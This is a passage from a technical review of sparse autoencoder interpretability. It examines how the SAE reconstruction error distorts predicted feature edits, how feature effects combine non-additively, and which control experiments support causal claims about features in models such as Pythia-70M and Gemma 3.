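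Better predictions of the coefficients should give better predictions of the model's output, but they gave worse ones. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Each prediction supplied new coefficients for the SAE at layer 4, the error kept its value from before the edit, and the model ran on from there. The table gives the average difference between the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb and the true change, over 4,893 edits:

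| Coefficients at layer 4, with the old error | Average error in log odds |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen entering features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even with the exact coefficients, keeping the error fixed gave a worse prediction than assuming the edit would have no effect. Using the new error as well reproduced the true change up to rounding, because the reconstruction and the error then add up to the new activation. The mistake therefore comes from keeping the error fixed when it changes.

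Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 has three features with perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂ and v₃, and the activation at its layer is 5v₁ + 2v₂ + 1.9v₃. The SAE selects the first two features, and the error is 1.9v₃. If an edit at an earlier layer raises the third component to 2.1, the SAE selects the first and third features instead, and the error becomes 2v₂. The activation moves by only 0.2, but the reconstruction changes by −2v₂ + 2.1v₃, a vector of length 2.9, and the change in the error cancels all but 0.2v₃ of it.

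Combining the new coefficients with the old error gives 5v₁ + 2.1v₃ + 1.9v₃, or 5v₁ + 4v₃, which counts the third component twice and omits the second. Using the old coefficients with the old error gives an activation that is wrong by only 0.2. On the five pairs of real SAEs, the median contribution of the entering and leaving features was 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the activation.

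The problem gets worse over two layers. When Li decoded the predicted coefficients at a middle layer and passed on only that change, the relative error in the coefficients one layer later was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Using exact coefficients at the middle layer did no better, with an error of 0.996. A gradient taken through both layers without decoding in between had an error of only 0.053.

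The cutoff also affects comparisons between graphs from different training runs. Li rewrote the directions of one SAE as sparse combinations of another's. This recovered 85% of the squared size of a graph when the combinations could use all of the second SAE's features, and 47% when they could use only the features it had selected. Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. One SAE's features may therefore include part of what another SAE leaves in its error.

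The output test covers one pair of SAEs, one task and edits to single features at the last token of a prompt. Li excluded a second task because Pythia-70M performed it too poorly. Both models are small, and the study does not include JumpReLU SAEs, whose coefficients also jump when they cross a threshold. Still, the algebra applies to any SAE whose selection changes. The remedy is to rerun the model after each edit, which gives the exact result and, on a graphics processor, was about three times as fast as building the margin graph.

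### Changing several features at once

Explanations and steering methods usually involve several features, whose combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 features with the largest coefficients on each prompt and measured the output each time. They subtracted the removed features from the original activation, so the error and all other features stayed fixed.

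They then fitted an additive model, which gives each feature a fixed effect, and calculated the share of the output's variance that it leaves unexplained. Suppose either of two features is enough to make the output 1, so the output is 0 only when both are missing. The best additive model predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the output is 0.1875, so the model leaves a third of it unexplained.

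In the main tests, on six tasks and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the median unexplained share was between 1.5 and 8%. On three of the tasks, it was 11 to 28% at the earliest layers tested, where more of the model's computation follows the edit. In all 18 combinations of task and model, the share was lower with SAE features than with randomly rotated directions that spanned the same space and had the same sum, though in one case only barely. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 2% with SAE features and 12% with rotated directions. This is evidence for using SAE features as units in causal experiments, even though their effects are not strictly additive.

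Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions further, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. Pair terms mattered more for steering with many features at once, where the features' separate effects were a poor guide to the result. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. Pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78 overall but lowered it for some subjects, including law.

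A low reconstruction error did not make joint effects easier to predict. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B and counted how often the additive model got the direction of a joint effect wrong. Across prompts and SAEs, the FVU's correlation with these mistakes ranged from −0.11 to −0.01 on three tasks. The FVU also barely correlated (0.01 to 0.03) with how far the additive model's top-ranked combination fell short of the best one. The unexplained share correlated with both kinds of mistake, at 0.20 to 0.43.

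This result means that separately measured effects may not combine as expected, even when the FVU is low. It does not show that the error is harmless, because the experiment never removes the error and so cannot measure what the model loses without it.

### Checks on a causal claim

Four runs of the model are enough to carry out both kinds of edit with the right baselines: on x, on x̂, and on each with the feature zeroed. Subtracting the feature's effect without the error from its effect with the error gives an interaction:

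[m(x) − m(x − fⱼvⱼ)] − [m(x̂) − m(x̂ − fⱼvⱼ)]

This value is 0, −3 and 3 for the three rows of the plural example. A negative value means the feature has less effect when the error is present, as when the error contains a backup copy. A positive value means the feature works only in combination with the error. An experimenter who reports only one of the two edits cannot tell these cases apart.

The same runs also give the effect of ablating only the error, m(x) − m(x̂), which is 1, 0 and 3 in the example. This check is not enough by itself. The effect is zero in the saturating case because the feature can keep m unchanged when the error is removed, just as the error can when the feature is removed. Makelov and colleagues' necessity test adds the opposite condition, which keeps the error and replaces the reconstruction with its average.

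The error can have an effect without carrying the fact in question. Kutsyk's test is more specific because it copies in the error from a sentence with the other grammatical number. In the proportional case, where a singular subject has a strength of 0, this would lower the output from 3 to 2. The experimenter can also remove the activation's whole component along vⱼ, not just the part the coefficient describes. That would remove all 3 units in the example, but in a real model it would also remove parts of other features that overlap with vⱼ.

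Edits to other features provide a further control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares each set of removed features with a random set of the same size. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, show why such a comparison can matter. They searched two Gemma 3 models for SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, screened out those that mainly tracked the format of the prompt, and made error-preserving edits to the remaining 55. On the tokens of the question and the answer options, these edits changed the log odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for edits to randomly chosen active features.

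Editing the selected features corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, and editing the random ones corrected 0.06%. At the last token of the prompt, editing the random features changed the log odds more. Without the random features as a control, the edits would have looked like much stronger evidence that the selected features cause wrong answers. The random features did not exactly match the selected ones in how often they were active or in edit size, so a closer match could change the comparison. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also did not ablate the reconstruction error, so the effects may have been small because the features matter little or because the error carries some of the same information.
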